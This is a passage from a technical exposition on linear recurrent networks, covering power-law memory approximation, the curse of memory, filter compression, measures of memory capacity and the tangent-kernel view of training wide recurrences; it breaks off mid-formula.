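Blurring causes less error when neighbouring inputs resemble each other, because the average around lag K is then close to the input at lag K. If inputs k steps apart have correlation q^k, the lower bound on the error becomes 1 - 3n/((1 - q)K), or zero if that is negative. A lower bound alone does not prove that the task gets easier, but the filter above shows why it does. The filter reproduces slow oscillations well and removes fast ones, and correlated inputs consist mostly of slow ones. For K = 1,000 and 101 states, an idealized filter that passes exactly the frequencies within the same range and blocks the rest would have the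 following errors.

| Correlation between neighbouring inputs | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 |

### Filters that fade slowly

A long memory need not be expensive if it does not have to be sharp. Consider the filter L_j = (j + 1)^(-1.5), which falls as a power of the lag. It decays more slowly than any exponential, and its Hankel matrix has infinite rank, so no finite recurrence reproduces it exactly. Yet a few modes come very close. A power is a continuous mixture of exponentials,

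(j + 1)^(-p) = (1/Γ(p)) ∫ t^(p-1) e^(-(j+1)t) dt

where the integral runs over all t above zero and Γ(p) is a constant, the gamma function at p. Replacing the integral with a sum over a few values of t leaves one mode, with eigenvalue e^(-t), for each value. For p = 1.5, the thirteen values e^-10, e^-9, ..., e^2 give a filter within half a per cent of the power law at each of the first thousand lags. Seven more extend the match to a million lags. Each mode covers a range of lags near its own time constant, and since the ranges grow geometrically, the number of modes grows only with the logarithm of the length.

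Song (2026), in *The Cost of Long Memory*, studies forecasting the next value of a random series when the best forecast weights past values by a power law with exponent p greater than 1. The paper proves that, for large n, the smallest extra mean squared error an n-state recurrence can achieve, compared with that best forecast, lies between two curves of the form e^(-c√n) with different constants c. The number of states needed for an extra error τ therefore grows as the square of log(1/τ). Once n is large enough for the formula to apply, reducing the extra error from 10^-2 to 10^-4 takes about four times as many states.

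The upper curve comes from sums of exponentials like the one above. Better accuracy requires both more closely spaced modes and a longer range of lags, and each requirement contributes one factor of log(1/τ). The lower curve comes from the Hankel matrix. An n-state recurrence has a Hankel matrix of rank at most n. The singular values of the target convolution's Hankel matrix determine how closely any matrix of rank n can approximate it. Widom showed in 1966 that for power laws these singular values fall as e^(-c√n), so some error of that order always remains.

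Song's theorem also covers recurrences whose filters stop abruptly at some lag, which a pure recurrence with few states cannot do. Including them makes the lower bound stronger, and the upper bound does not depend on the cutoff. The thirteen-mode filter drops below the power law beyond the last lag it fits, so the error is about as small without a cutoff as with one.

A predictor that uses only a fixed window of past values needs more memory than a recurrence for the same accuracy. Song compares them on series with fractional long memory, whose correlations decay so slowly that their sum is infinite. The number of states the recurrence needs still grows as log^2(1/τ), but the extra error of a window of L values falls only as 1/L, so reducing that error a hundredfold takes a window a hundred times as long.

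The limiting factor is how close the eigenvalues can get to the unit circle. In the thirteen-mode example, the slowest mode has an eigenvalue of 0.99995 and a time constant of about 22,000 steps. Song proves that any recurrence whose state contracts by at least a fixed factor per step, even a nonlinear one, has a minimum error on power-law targets. Reducing the error below that minimum requires a contraction factor closer to 1. For p = 1.5, reducing the error a hundredfold requires the gap between the contraction factor and 1 to be about ten times smaller, apart from a logarithmic factor.

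Song trained diagonal recurrences with all eigenvalues held below a fixed limit. At the largest width, the models left about 1.1% of the variance unexplained for a power-law target, 0.0007% for an exponential target that decayed at the limiting rate, and 4.5% for an exponential target that decayed more slowly than the limit allowed. Adding states did not reduce the 4.5% error.

### The curse of memory

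An earlier result appears to contradict this. Li, E and colleagues (2020), in *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied a continuous-time version of the linear recurrence and filters that fall as t^-(1+ω), where a small ω means long memory. They found that a number of states of order

ω ε^(-1/ω)

is enough for an error of ε. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 takes 10 states for ω = 1, 50 for ω = 0.5, and a billion for ω = 0.1. They named this growth the curse of memory, after the curse of dimensionality, the exponential cost of approximating functions of many variables.

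The two results measure error differently. Li and colleagues use the largest error over all inputs of size at most 1, which equals the sum of the absolute differences between the two filters. Song's error is an average over a random series and behaves like the sum of the squared differences. The two measures differ greatly when the filter decays slowly. With ω = 0.1, cutting the filter off after 40 lags leaves a typical error of 0.1 on white noise. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 for every input of size at most 1 takes about 10^20 lags, because an input that stays at 1 adds up all the small coefficients that were cut off.

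The formula of Li and colleagues gives a sufficient number of states, and they left open whether fewer would do. They cut the filter off at a late lag and apply a general theorem on smooth, exponentially decaying filters, which does not use the filter's exact shape. For an exact power law, far fewer states suffice even under their strict measure. With modes spaced as in the thirteen-mode example, fewer than sixty are needed to reach an error of about 0.1 at ω = 0.1, though the slowest has a time constant of about 10^22 steps. Li and colleagues cover a much wider class of filters, for which only the smoothness and the rate of decay are known. They also ask how the number of states grows as memory lengthens at a fixed error, whereas Song fixes the exponent and reduces the error.

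For training, the second half of the curse, Li and colleagues do prove a lower bound. Their target filter has a short-term part that the model already fits and a bump centred at lag 1/ω. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the time until the error changes noticeably is at least of order ω^2 e^(c/ω) for some positive constant c, so it grows exponentially with the lag of the bump. The cause is again the vanishing gradient, because a mismatch at lag t is multiplied by e^(-wt) in the gradient, where w is a mode's decay rate. In their experiments, the error stayed on long plateaus when the target had long memory, including with a tanh network and the Adam optimizer, a common variant of gradient descent.

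### Compressing a trained convolution

In 2023, Massaroli and colleagues used these ideas to speed up language models built on long convolutions, chiefly Hyena. A small neural network generates Hyena's filters, so they may not correspond to a small recurrence, and text generation is slow. Their method, Laughing Hyena, replaces each trained filter with a recurrence of fixed size. It keeps the coefficient at lag 0 as a direct term and fits the others with a sum of n complex exponentials, using gradient descent to minimize the squared differences. The fit uses only the filters, not text. A standard inequality bounds the output error by the filter error times the size of the input.

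We can estimate how many states a recurrence needs from the singular values of the filter's Hankel matrix. By a theorem of Adamjan, Arov and Krein, the distance from this matrix to the nearest Hankel matrix of rank n equals its (n+1)th largest singular value. If the singular values drop sharply after the sixteenth, sixteen states should be enough. Massaroli and colleagues found that the effective dimension of their models' filters starts high and falls during training.

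They tested the compressed models on standard benchmarks. A model must predict the last word of a passage in LAMBADA, choose the better of two solutions to an everyday physical problem in PIQA, and choose the most plausible of four continuations in HellaSwag. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a model with 154 million parameters.

| Filters | LAMBADA | PIQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original convolutions | 43.2 | 64.6 | 34.1 |
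| 16 states each | 43.1 | 64.7 | 34.1 |
| 8 states each | 0.0 | 51.5 | 32.7 |
| 4 states each | 0.0 | 53.7 | 26.4 |

With 16 states, the compressed model matched the original. With 8 states, it failed completely on LAMBADA and was close to guessing on PIQA. At 1.3 billion parameters, the recurrent version generated text at ten times the peak rate of a comparable Transformer and 1.5 times that of the original Hyena. These figures are for small models from 2023, run on the hardware and software of that time.

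Some trained filters probably don't compress so well. When Fu and colleagues trained the coefficients of long convolutions directly, the filters came out jagged and noisy, unlike S4's smooth ones. A filter of T unrelated coefficients needs about T/2 states, so filters this noisy can't be compressed much. The noise also hurt accuracy. On ListOps, the nested-list task, the direct convolutions reached 53.4%, against 59.6% for S4. Averaging each coefficient with its neighbours raised this to 59.8%, and shrinking all coefficients towards zero raised it to 60.3%.

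## What the convolution weights say about a model's memory

The lag profile of a trained linear recurrent layer is the size of the coefficient L_j = C A^j B plotted against the lag j. It shows which lags the layer uses.

### Computing the lag profile

Computing the convolution weights requires only the trained matrices. The weight at lag k is CA^kB, so each additional lag takes one more multiplication by A. If the layer has learned linear maps directly before and after the recurrence, B and C should include them. A layer trained as a convolution already has these weights, so they don't need to be computed.

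If the model has one input and one output, the size of L_j is its absolute value. Otherwise L_j is a matrix, and its size depends on the choice of matrix norm. The largest singular value is the length of the largest output change that an input change of length 1 can cause. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, combines the effects of all input directions. For a diagonal L_j with diagonal entries 3 and 4, the largest singular value is 4 and the Frobenius norm is 5.

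The profile measures how much the output changes when the input j steps back changes. Because the layer is linear, adding δ to that input adds exactly L_j δ to the output, whatever the other inputs are. In the two-state example with the filter 0.5^j + 0.9^j, the first three coefficients are 2, 1.4 and 1.06, so raising the first input from 1 to 2 raises the first three outputs by those amounts.

A norm discards signs, so the filters 1, -1 and 1, 1 have the same profile, even though the first computes the difference between neighbouring inputs and the second computes their sum. For a single input and output, it is better to plot the coefficients themselves.

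### Four measures of memory

People use the word "memory" for several properties of a recurrent layer, and these can disagree.

Each mode has its own time constant, which depends only on A. For a mode with eigenvalue a, the time constant is -1/ln|a| steps, or about 9.5 for a = 0.9.

The mean lag belongs to the whole filter. It is the average of all lags, each counted in proportion to the norm of its coefficient:

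mean lag = (0 × ‖L_0‖ + 1 × ‖L_1‖ + 2 × ‖L_2‖ + ...) / (‖L_0‖ + ‖L_1‖ + ‖L_2‖ + ...)

For one mode with a positive eigenvalue a, the average lag, weighted by the size of the convolution weights, is a/(1 - a). Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025) build their measure on this average in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*. They prove that for linear maps it is the only score that meets two conditions. A map that uses only the input k steps back must score k, and the sum of two maps that use different inputs must score the average of their scores, weighted by the size of each map.

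The mean lag can still mislead. A filter with equal coefficients at lags 0 and 18 and zeros elsewhere has a mean lag of 9 but doesn't use lag 9. Long, weak tails also have a large effect on the mean. The power-law filter (j + 1)^(-1.5) has more than half of its total weight at lags 0 and 1, yet its mean lag is about 23 over the first thousand lags, about 765 over the first million, and infinite without a cutoff.

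Resolution is how sharply a filter singles out one past input. One measure of it is the square of the sum of the absolute coefficients, divided by the sum of their squares. This ratio is 1 for a single spike and k for k equal coefficients, so it is the effective number of inputs the filter averages. For one mode with a positive eigenvalue a, the ratio is (1 + a)/(1 - a).

Memory capacity, which Herbert Jaeger introduced in the early 2000s, describes the state instead of the filter, so it doesn't depend on the trained readout C. The capacity at lag j is the fraction of the variance of the input x_{t-j} that the best linear readout of the state h_t for that lag can explain. It ranges from 0 for no memory to 1 for perfect recall. The total capacity is the sum over all lags, including lag 0.

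For independent inputs, the total capacity cannot exceed the number of states n. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2024), in *Memory of Recurrent Networks*, give a short proof for a single input channel. Suppose the inputs have variance 1. The state is the sum of the vectors A^j B, each multiplied by the input from j steps back, so its covariance matrix is

G = B B^T + (A B)(A B)^T + (A^2 B)(A^2 B)^T + ...

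where T marks a transpose. The covariance between the state and the input j steps back is A^j B, and the standard formula for linear regression gives the capacity at lag j as

(A^j B)^T G^-1 (A^j B)

The capacities at all lags sum to the trace of G^-1 G, which is n because G^-1 G is the n × n identity matrix. The capacities at the individual lags are the numbers g_j from the argument about approximating a delay.

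If G has no inverse, inputs cannot move the state in every direction. Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020) proved in *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks* that the capacity is then the rank of the matrix with columns B, AB, ..., A^(n-1) B. Researchers had long assumed this without proof. Almost every random choice of A and B gives the full capacity n, as long as A is stable. The total is therefore of little use for describing a particular network, and the useful information is how the capacity is spread over the lags.

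Ballarin and colleagues also prove that the spread does not depend on B. When A is diagonal, rescaling each state entry turns any B without zeros into a column of ones and leaves A unchanged, so the spread depends only on A's eigenvalues.

Many published measurements of memory capacity contradict the theory, and Ballarin and colleagues trace the discrepancy to numerical error. A simulation with 100 states and 10,000 steps overestimates the capacity at each lag by about 0.01, so adding up 500 lags gives about 105 instead of 100. Computing the formula directly can also fail, because for common random matrices G is too close to singular to invert accurately in double precision. Some studies had recommended particular network designs because of such errors.

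### The averager and the delay line

An averager and a delay line can both have a mean lag of 9. The averager has one state, with A = 0.9 and B = C = 1, so its coefficients are 0.9^j and add up to 10. The delay line is a ten-state shift register that outputs the input from nine steps earlier, so its only nonzero coefficient is L_9 = 1.

If the input nine steps back was 10 and all others were 0, the delay line outputs 10 and the averager outputs 3.87. The averager would also output 3.87 if the current input were 3.87 and all earlier ones were 0. Its coefficient at lag 9 is 0.387, which is 3.9% of the sum of its coefficients. With independent inputs of variance 1, its state has a variance of 5.26, and the input nine steps back contributes 0.387^2 = 0.15 of that, or 2.9%. This percentage is also the memory capacity at lag 9. The best estimate of the old input is 0.074 times the state, with a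 mean squared error of 0.97, compared with 1 for always guessing zero.

In a third layer, the time constant differs from the other measures. The layer is a ring of ten states, which Ballarin and colleagues call a cyclic reservoir. It works like the shift register, except that the last entry returns to the first place instead of disappearing, and every entry shrinks by a tenth per step. All ten eigenvalues have size 0.9. The readout takes the last entry, so the filter has its largest coefficient at lag 9 and weaker repeats at lags 19, 29 and so on.

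| | Averager | Delay line | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Longest time constant | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Mean lag | 9 | 9 | 14.4 |
| Inputs effectively averaged | 19 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Share of the coefficients' total at lag 9 | 3.9% | 100% | 65% |
| Capacity at lag 9 | 2.9% | 100% | 88% |
| Total capacity | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The averager and the ring have the same time constant, but the ring can nearly reproduce the input from nine steps back. The delay line reproduces that input exactly, although all its eigenvalues are zero. The time constant describes how quickly a mode fades, but with several states the modes can reinforce one another at one lag and cancel at others.

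### Temporal Range in trained agents

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues applied their measure to agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The agents' networks are nonlinear, so the measure uses the derivative of an output with respect to an earlier observation in place of L_j. This derivative varies with the input.

In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and can see everything it needs at each step. A harder version hides part of the cart's state, so the agent has to infer it from several observations. In Copy-k, the agent must output the observation from k steps earlier. The study compared two standard gated networks (GRU and LSTM), a recurrent network designed for long memory (LEM) and a model built from linear recurrences (LinOSS). The table shows the average Temporal Range in steps. The last column shows a perfect copier's score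 under the study's formula on a 32-step window, the length listed in the study's settings.

| Task | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS | Perfect copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 9.9 | 1.9 | 9.6 | 12.4 | |
| CartPole, partly hidden | 12.5 | 4.4 | 13.7 | 12.5 | |
| Copy-1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| Copy-3 | 12.1 | 7.9 | 17.3 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Copy-5 | 15.1 | 10.5 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 13.9 |
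| Copy-10 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 16.7 | 18.4 |

The scores rise with k for most of the networks, but they are far above k when k is small. Much of this excess comes from the formula, although Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the excess in LEM and LinOSS to slow modes. For each observation, the formula averages the derivatives of all later outputs in the window, then uses the distance from the observation to the end of the window instead of to the output that the observation affects. A perfect copier scores exactly k if only the final output matters. If the agent produces an output at every step, as in these tasks, a perfect copier gets the score in the last column. The GRU earned 98% of the maximum normalized reward on Copy-1, and its score of 8.4 is close to a perfect copier's 7.7.

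The study's variant of the measure, which takes the largest derivative instead of the mean, supports this explanation. A perfect copier would score 16 on Copy-1 with that variant, and the four networks scored between 15.5 and 16.0.

The formula also leaves out lag 0, the current input. An agent that relied almost entirely on the current observation and very slightly on the previous one would still score 7.7, so the scores near 10 on CartPole do not show that those networks rely on a long history. A layer with a fixed filter cannot score below 7.7 if it uses any past input. The GRU was able to score 1.9 on CartPole because its derivatives change within the window.

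Tests with shortened histories give more direct evidence. The researchers rebuilt the hidden state of larger LEM networks from only the most recent observations, using windows one step longer than the Temporal Range of a small network, rounded up, and windows half that long. On Copy-10, the reward was 0.98 out of 1 with the full window of 18 steps. It fell to 0.05 with 9 steps, because nine observations do not include the one from ten steps earlier. On Copy-3, the half window of 7 steps still contained the required observation, and the reward fell only from 0.97 to 0.84.

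In general, the mean lag is not a safe guide to window length. The averager has a mean lag of nine steps, but a ten-step window covers only 65% of the total of its coefficients.

### Slow modes that leave no trace

A mode with an eigenvalue near 1 gives the model long memory only if B maps some of the input into that mode and C maps the mode to the output. For example, the matrix A with rows (0.745, 0.245) and (0.245, 0.745) has eigenvalues 0.99, for the direction (1, 1), and 0.5, for the direction (1, -1). The slow mode, with eigenvalue 0.99, has a time constant of about 100 steps.

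With B = (1, -1) and C = (1, 0), every input enters the state along the fast direction, so the slow mode stays at zero. The convolution weight at lag j is 0.5^j, which gives a mean lag of 1.

With B = (1, 0) and C = (1, -1), each input excites both modes, but the output is the difference between the state's two entries, which the slow mode does not affect. The filter is again 0.5^j. Fifty steps after a single input of 1, the state is still about (0.30, 0.30), but the output is zero to fourteen decimal places.

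No entry of A is zero in this example, so inspecting the matrix would not reveal the problem. Computing either the filter or the multipliers r_i in its sum of exponentials reveals it.

A mode with a small multiplier is an intermediate case. The filter 0.5^j + 0.001 × 0.99^j has a mean lag of 5.7, but its slow mode contributes just a thousandth of the coefficient at lag 0. When the inputs are independent, the slow mode raises the variance of the output by about 0.3%. Whether such a tail matters depends on the inputs, because all of the tail's coefficients add up when the input is constant.

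### What the state retains and what the output uses

The two versions of the example have the same filter but different memory capacities. In the version with B = (1, -1), the total capacity is 1, because the inputs reach only one direction of the state. In the version with B = (1, 0), it is 2, and the state contains information about old inputs that this readout discards and another could use. It contains little about any single input from long ago. The best linear readout would explain about 0.8% of the variance of an independent input from 50 steps back, because traces of all the other inputs overlap in the same two numbers.

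A sequence of states contains much more information than a single state. Ng and Kutz (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Neural Networks as Time-Delay Embeddings*, study a linear recurrence without a readout and ask whether a list of its successive states preserves the input sequence. Their motivation is Takens' theorem, by which, under mild conditions, a long enough list of past measurements of one quantity determines the state of the whole system that produced it, up to a smooth change of coordinates. If a list of hidden states determines the list of measurements, it also determines the system's state in the same sense.

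For the averager, the recovery takes one subtraction:

x_t = h_t - 0.9 h_{t-1}

Subtracting the transition matrix times the previous state from the current state gives the latest input exactly. The input nine steps back follows in the same way from h_{t-9} and h_{t-10}. Ng and Kutz prove that recovery is possible for every scalar recurrence and every symmetric matrix, and they give a sufficient condition on the singular values for general matrices. The subtraction works for any transition matrix, so the matrix affects only the accuracy of the recovery.

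For a scalar recurrence, Ng and Kutz bound the condition number, the largest factor by which relative errors can grow, by (1 + |a|)/|1 - |a||. This is 19 for a = 0.9 and 199 for a = 0.99, regardless of the number of steps. For |a| = 1, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. Slower modes therefore make exact recovery more sensitive to errors. Ng and Kutz suggest this partly explains why the eigenvalues of trained networks tend to lie inside the unit circle, but they do not analyse training.

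These results describe what the states retain, but they cannot show which inputs an output depends on, because the model has no output matrix C. The averager's sequence of states determines every past input, but its output at any one step is only a blurred average of them.

A forecasting experiment in *HiPPO Zoo* (Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson, 2026) shows how the training objective can change what a readout uses while the state stays the same. The paper uses HiPPO, the theory that supplied S4's transition matrix. A HiPPO state holds the coefficients of a polynomial approximation to the recent past, so we can decode the state back into a curve and look at it.

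The researchers generated a random signal of 20,000 steps that mixed fast and slow variation and fitted two linear forecasters to it. One predicted the next 4 steps and the other the next 32. Both summarized the past in a state of 64 coefficients with the same fixed dynamics, so they differed only in forecast length and in the linear map from the state to the forecast. The researchers limited the rank of this map, which forced it to ignore most directions of the state, and then decoded the part of the history it still used.

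The full state reproduced the recent history well in both cases. The short-horizon forecaster used fine detail at small lags, while the long-horizon forecaster used smoother structure that reached further back. Goffinet and colleagues show this in plots for one synthetic signal and report no numerical measure of the difference, so the experiment illustrates the effect but does not estimate its size in trained language models. It does show that a model's memory cannot be determined from its transition matrix alone, since both forecasters had the same one.

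### Correlated inputs, input scale and later layers

The memory capacity limit of n assumes independent inputs. If inputs k steps apart instead have a correlation of 0.9^k, a layer with A = 0 stores only the current input, but its state still explains 15% of the variance of the input nine steps back. With a single state, its capacity summed over all lags is 5.3, which exceeds the limit of 1 for independent inputs. Gonon and colleagues therefore replace the limit n with bounds that also depend on how the inputs are correlated.

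The averager gains even more from the correlation. With the same filter, its state explains 61% of the variance of the input nine steps back, compared with 2.9% for independent inputs. The lag profile still gives the exact effect of changing one input alone, but neighbouring inputs vary together in correlated data, so it no longer shows how well the output tracks a particular past input. Correlation also affects which filter training produces, which is a separate question for networks of ordinary width.

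A layer with a better memory can be worse at forecasting. With the same correlated inputs, the memoryless layer explains 81% of the variance of the next input, which is the best possible forecast, while the averager explains only 45%. Gonon and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Marzen, which found more generally that linear networks optimized for memory capacity do not necessarily forecast well, and that those optimized for forecasting do not necessarily have a high memory capacity.

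The scale of the inputs also affects the profile. Multiplying all inputs by the same constant changes every norm by the same factor and leaves the mean lag unchanged, but rescaling only one of several channels can change it. If a layer uses temperature over short lags and pressure over long ones, then expressing pressure in kilopascals instead of pascals makes its coefficients a thousand times larger, and the mean lag rises even though the layer's outputs are identical. Multiplying each column of L_j by the standard deviation of its input channel before taking the norm removes this dependence. Plotting each channel separately also avoids the problem.

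The profile of one layer can differ greatly from that of the network. When all the coefficients are positive, the mean lags of stacked linear layers add up, so two averagers in a row have a mean lag of 18. A later layer can also cancel an earlier one. If a convolution with the filter 1, -0.9 follows the averager, the combined filter is 1, 0, 0 and so on, which returns only the current input. Together the two layers have no memory of the past, although the first has a mean lag of 9.

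A network with nonlinear functions between its layers has no single filter that applies to every input sequence. The derivative of its final output with respect to each input gives a memory profile, as in Temporal Range, but the profile can differ for each sequence. Averaging the profiles over many sequences can hide a lag that matters a great deal in a few of them.

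## Why training a very wide linear recurrence amounts to training a weighted convolution

A convolution and a recurrence with enough states can compute the same filters, but gradient descent trains them differently. In a convolution, each lag coefficient is itself a parameter, and the output is a linear function of the parameters. In a recurrence, the coefficient at lag j is C A^j B, so a small change to one entry of A can alter the coefficient at every lag from 1 onwards, by amounts that depend on all the other entries. Emami and colleagues prove that when the state is very large, gradient descent trains the recurrence as it would train a convolution in which the coefficient at lag j changes at its own fixed rate, set by the scale factor rho_j.

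### Why a product learns at a different speed

A recurrence with one state already shows the effect at lag 0, where the coefficient is L_0 = C B, a product of two numbers. Let g be the derivative of the error with respect to L_0, and let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A convolution stores L_0 directly and changes it by -ηg in one step. The recurrence changes C by -ηgB and B by -ηgC, so to first order the product changes by

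-ηg (B^2 + C^2)

With B = C = 1, L_0 moves twice as fast as in the convolution. With B = C = 0.1 it moves 0.02 times as fast, and with B = C = 0 it never moves. This relative speed also changes during training, rising from 0.02 to 2 if B and C grow from 0.1 to 1.

With many states, the factor hardly changes. Suppose that

L_0 = (v_1 f_1 + v_2 f_2 + ... + v_n f_n) / √n

where all the v_i and f_i start as independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1. The factor is now the sum of all the squares divided by n, which is close to 2 for almost any random draw. With n = 10,000, raising L_0 by 1 takes a change of only 0.005 f_i in each v_i and 0.005 v_i in each f_i, because 10,000 small changes all push in the same direction. Afterwards the factor differs from its starting value by about one part in ten thousand. This wide model trains like a convolution whose coefficient moves twice as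 fast as usual.

### The tangent kernel

The same reasoning works for any model f(x, θ) with input x and parameters θ. Take one gradient step on a training input x', where g is the derivative of the error with respect to the model's output. Each parameter θ_k changes by -ηg times the derivative of f(x', θ) with respect to θ_k. To first order, the output for another input x then changes by -ηg K(x, x'), where

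K(x, x') = sum over k of (∂f(x, θ)/∂θ_k) (∂f(x', θ)/∂θ_k)

This function is the tangent kernel, which Jacot and co-authors introduced in 2018. It describes how a training step on x' changes the model's output for x. The effects of several training inputs add up.

In a model that is linear in its parameters, the derivatives do not depend on θ, so the kernel stays the same throughout training. In other models it usually changes, which makes training hard to analyse. Wide networks are an exception under the right scaling, because their kernel is an average over many random hidden units and approaches a fixed function as the width grows. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves this for a network with one hidden layer. Each parameter also moves so little that the kernel stays at this limit during training. In the limit, the network's predictions match at every training step those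 of a linear model with the same kernel and starting predictions.

To prove that a wide recurrence trains like a convolution, it is therefore enough to compare their kernels. Emami and colleagues use a convolution with adjustable speeds,

L_j = √rho_j θ_j

in which gradient descent updates θ_j and the positive number rho_j stays fixed. The square root enters twice, once in the derivative with respect to θ_j and once when the change in θ_j becomes a change in L_j. Each step thus changes L_j by -η rho_j times the derivative of the error with respect to L_j. For scalar inputs, the kernel between output t on the sequence x and output s on the sequence x' is

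K = rho_0 x_t x'_s + rho_1 x_{t-1} x'_{s-1} + rho_2 x_{t-2} x'_{s-2} + ...

The sum stops at the end of the shorter history. For example, take the third outputs on the sequences 4, 2, 1 and 1, 0, 2, with scale factors 2, 1.6 and 0.78 for lags 0, 1 and 2. The kernel between them is 2 × 1 × 2 + 1.6 × 2 × 0 + 0.78 × 4 × 1 = 7.12. The kernel of the second sequence with itself is 8.78, so a training step on the second sequence that raises its output by 1 raises the first sequence's output by 7.12/8.78, or about 0.81.

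### The recurrence at the start of training

Emami and colleagues write the recurrence as

h_t = (1/√n) W h_{t-1} + F x_t

y_t = (1/√n) V h_t

where V stands for the matrix that they call C. In the usual notation, A = W/√n, B = F and C = V/√n. Gradient descent updates W, F and V. Their entries start as independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variances nu_W, nu_F and nu_C. The state dimension n then goes to infinity, while the sequence length T and the numbers of inputs and outputs stay fixed.

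The variance nu_W determines whether the network is stable at the start. *Convergence of the spectral radius of a random matrix* (2020) proves that the largest eigenvalue of an n × n matrix with independent entries of variance 1 has size about √n, so the largest eigenvalue of A has size about √nu_W. Emami and colleagues give this limit as nu_W, which appears to be a slip. Correcting it leaves the stability condition unchanged, because √nu_W is below 1 exactly when nu_W is, but it changes the time constants. At nu_W = 0.9, the slowest mode has an eigenvalue of size 0.95 and a time constant of 19 steps, twice what an eigenvalue of size 0.9 would give.

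Before training, the lag coefficients are random, with mean zero and variance nu_C nu_F nu_W^j at lag j. In the wide limit they are independent of one another. The equivalent convolution must start from these same coefficients.

### Deriving the scale factors

The scale factor rho_j is the sum of the squared derivatives of L_j with respect to every entry of W, F and V. For one input and one output, two families of vectors give all these derivatives. The vector q_j = A^j F is what an input of 1 leaves in the state after j steps. The vector p_i = V A^i shows how strongly each state entry affects the output i steps later, apart from the factor 1/√n. The coefficient is

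L_j = V A^j F / √n

Its derivative with respect to entry k of V is entry k of q_j divided by √n, and its derivative with respect to entry k of F is entry k of p_j divided by √n. The matrix W appears j times in the product, so the product rule gives j terms. The derivative with respect to the entry of W in row k and column l is

(1/n) × (sum over i from 0 to j - 1 of p_i[k] q_{j-1-i}[l])

The sums of squares follow from the mean squares of these vectors' entries. Each entry of W q/√n is a sum of n random terms, and its variance is nu_W times the mean square of the entries of q. Multiplying by A thus multiplies the mean square by nu_W, so the entries of q_j have mean square nu_F nu_W^j and those of p_i have nu_C nu_W^i.

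| Parameters | Sum of squared derivatives of L_j | Value at lag 5 for nu_W = 0.3, nu_F = nu_C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| V | nu_F nu_W^j | 0.0024 |
| F | nu_C nu_W^j | 0.0024 |
| W | j nu_C nu_F nu_W^(j-1) | 0.0405 |

Adding the three contributions gives the formula of Emami and colleagues:

rho_j = (nu_F + nu_C) nu_W^j + j nu_F nu_C nu_W^(j-1)

The third row of the table keeps only the squares of the j terms and drops the cross terms. The cross terms contain inner products such as p_1 · p_2 and q_3 · q_4, which are negligible because multiplying a vector by a large Gaussian matrix turns it in a random direction, almost perpendicular to the original. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n, or 0.03 when n is 1,000.

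The same fact keeps the lags separate. For different lags j and k, the kernel between L_j and L_k contains only products such as q_j · q_k/n, which go to zero. A gradient step that changes the coefficient at lag 3 therefore doesn't change the one at lag 4, even though both depend on the same matrices. With several inputs and outputs, the entries of L_j separate in the same way, and all have the factor rho_j.

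The recurrence multiplies by the same W every time, so W and the vector are no longer independent after the first multiplication. Emami and colleagues handle this by conditioning on the earlier products. These determine how W acts on the vectors it has already multiplied, but on any perpendicular direction W still behaves like a fresh Gaussian matrix. Each new vector is almost perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the next product is again random. The small overlaps vanish in the limit because the number of steps stays fixed while n grows.

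### The earlier recurrent tangent kernel

In *The Recurrent Neural Tangent Kernel*, Alemohammad, Wang and colleagues (2020) had already derived the kernel of recurrent networks, including those with nonlinear functions between the steps, and proved that it stays constant during training in the wide limit. Emami and colleagues wrote the linear case as an explicit convolution and gave a formula for the speed at each lag.

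For a network without nonlinear functions, the earlier kernel can be used to check the formula. With unit variances for F and V, the kernel's factor at lag j is (j + 2) nu_W^j, whereas the formula above gives j nu_W^(j-1) + 2 nu_W^j. The two agree at nu_W = 1. They differ elsewhere because Alemohammad and colleagues train a matrix with entries of variance 1 and multiply it by a fixed constant √nu_W, which multiplies the contribution of W by nu_W. At nu_W = 0.3, the factor at lag 1 is 0.9 in their kernel and 1.6 in the formula above. The scale factors thus depend on which numbers gradient descent updates, as well as on the starting network.

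Alemohammad and colleagues also prove that, for sequences of equal length, a network with a separate matrix for every step has the same kernel as a recurrence, which shares one matrix across all steps. In the derivation above, the factor j in the contribution of W counts the places where the path from input to output crosses W. The kernels match because the products between different places vanish, as they would if each place had its own matrix.

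### Which lags the scale factors favour

The table shows the scale factors computed from the formula of Emami and colleagues for nu_F = nu_C = 1.

| Lag | nu_W = 0.3 | nu_W = 0.9 | nu_W = 0.99 | nu_W = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 4.6 | 10.9 | 12 |
| 20 | 2 × 10^-9 | 2.9 | 18 | 22 |
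| 50 | 10^-24 | 0.30 | 32 | 52 |
| 100 | about 10^-50 | 0.003 | 38 | 102 |

Emami and colleagues describe linear recurrences as implicitly biased toward short memory, which fits the case nu_W = 0.3 used in their experiments. There, gradient descent moves the coefficient at lag 10 almost ten thousand times more slowly than the one at lag 0. At nu_W = 0.9, the network is still stable, but the scale factor rises to about 4.7 at lag 8 and doesn't fall below its lag-0 value until lag 26. At nu_W = 1, on the edge of stability, the scale factor at lag j is j + 2, so the coefficient at lag 100 moves fifty-one times as fast as the one at lag 0.

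The claim that the factors decay geometrically rests on an upper bound,

rho_j ≤ (nu_C (T nu_F + 1) + nu_F) nu_W^(j-1)

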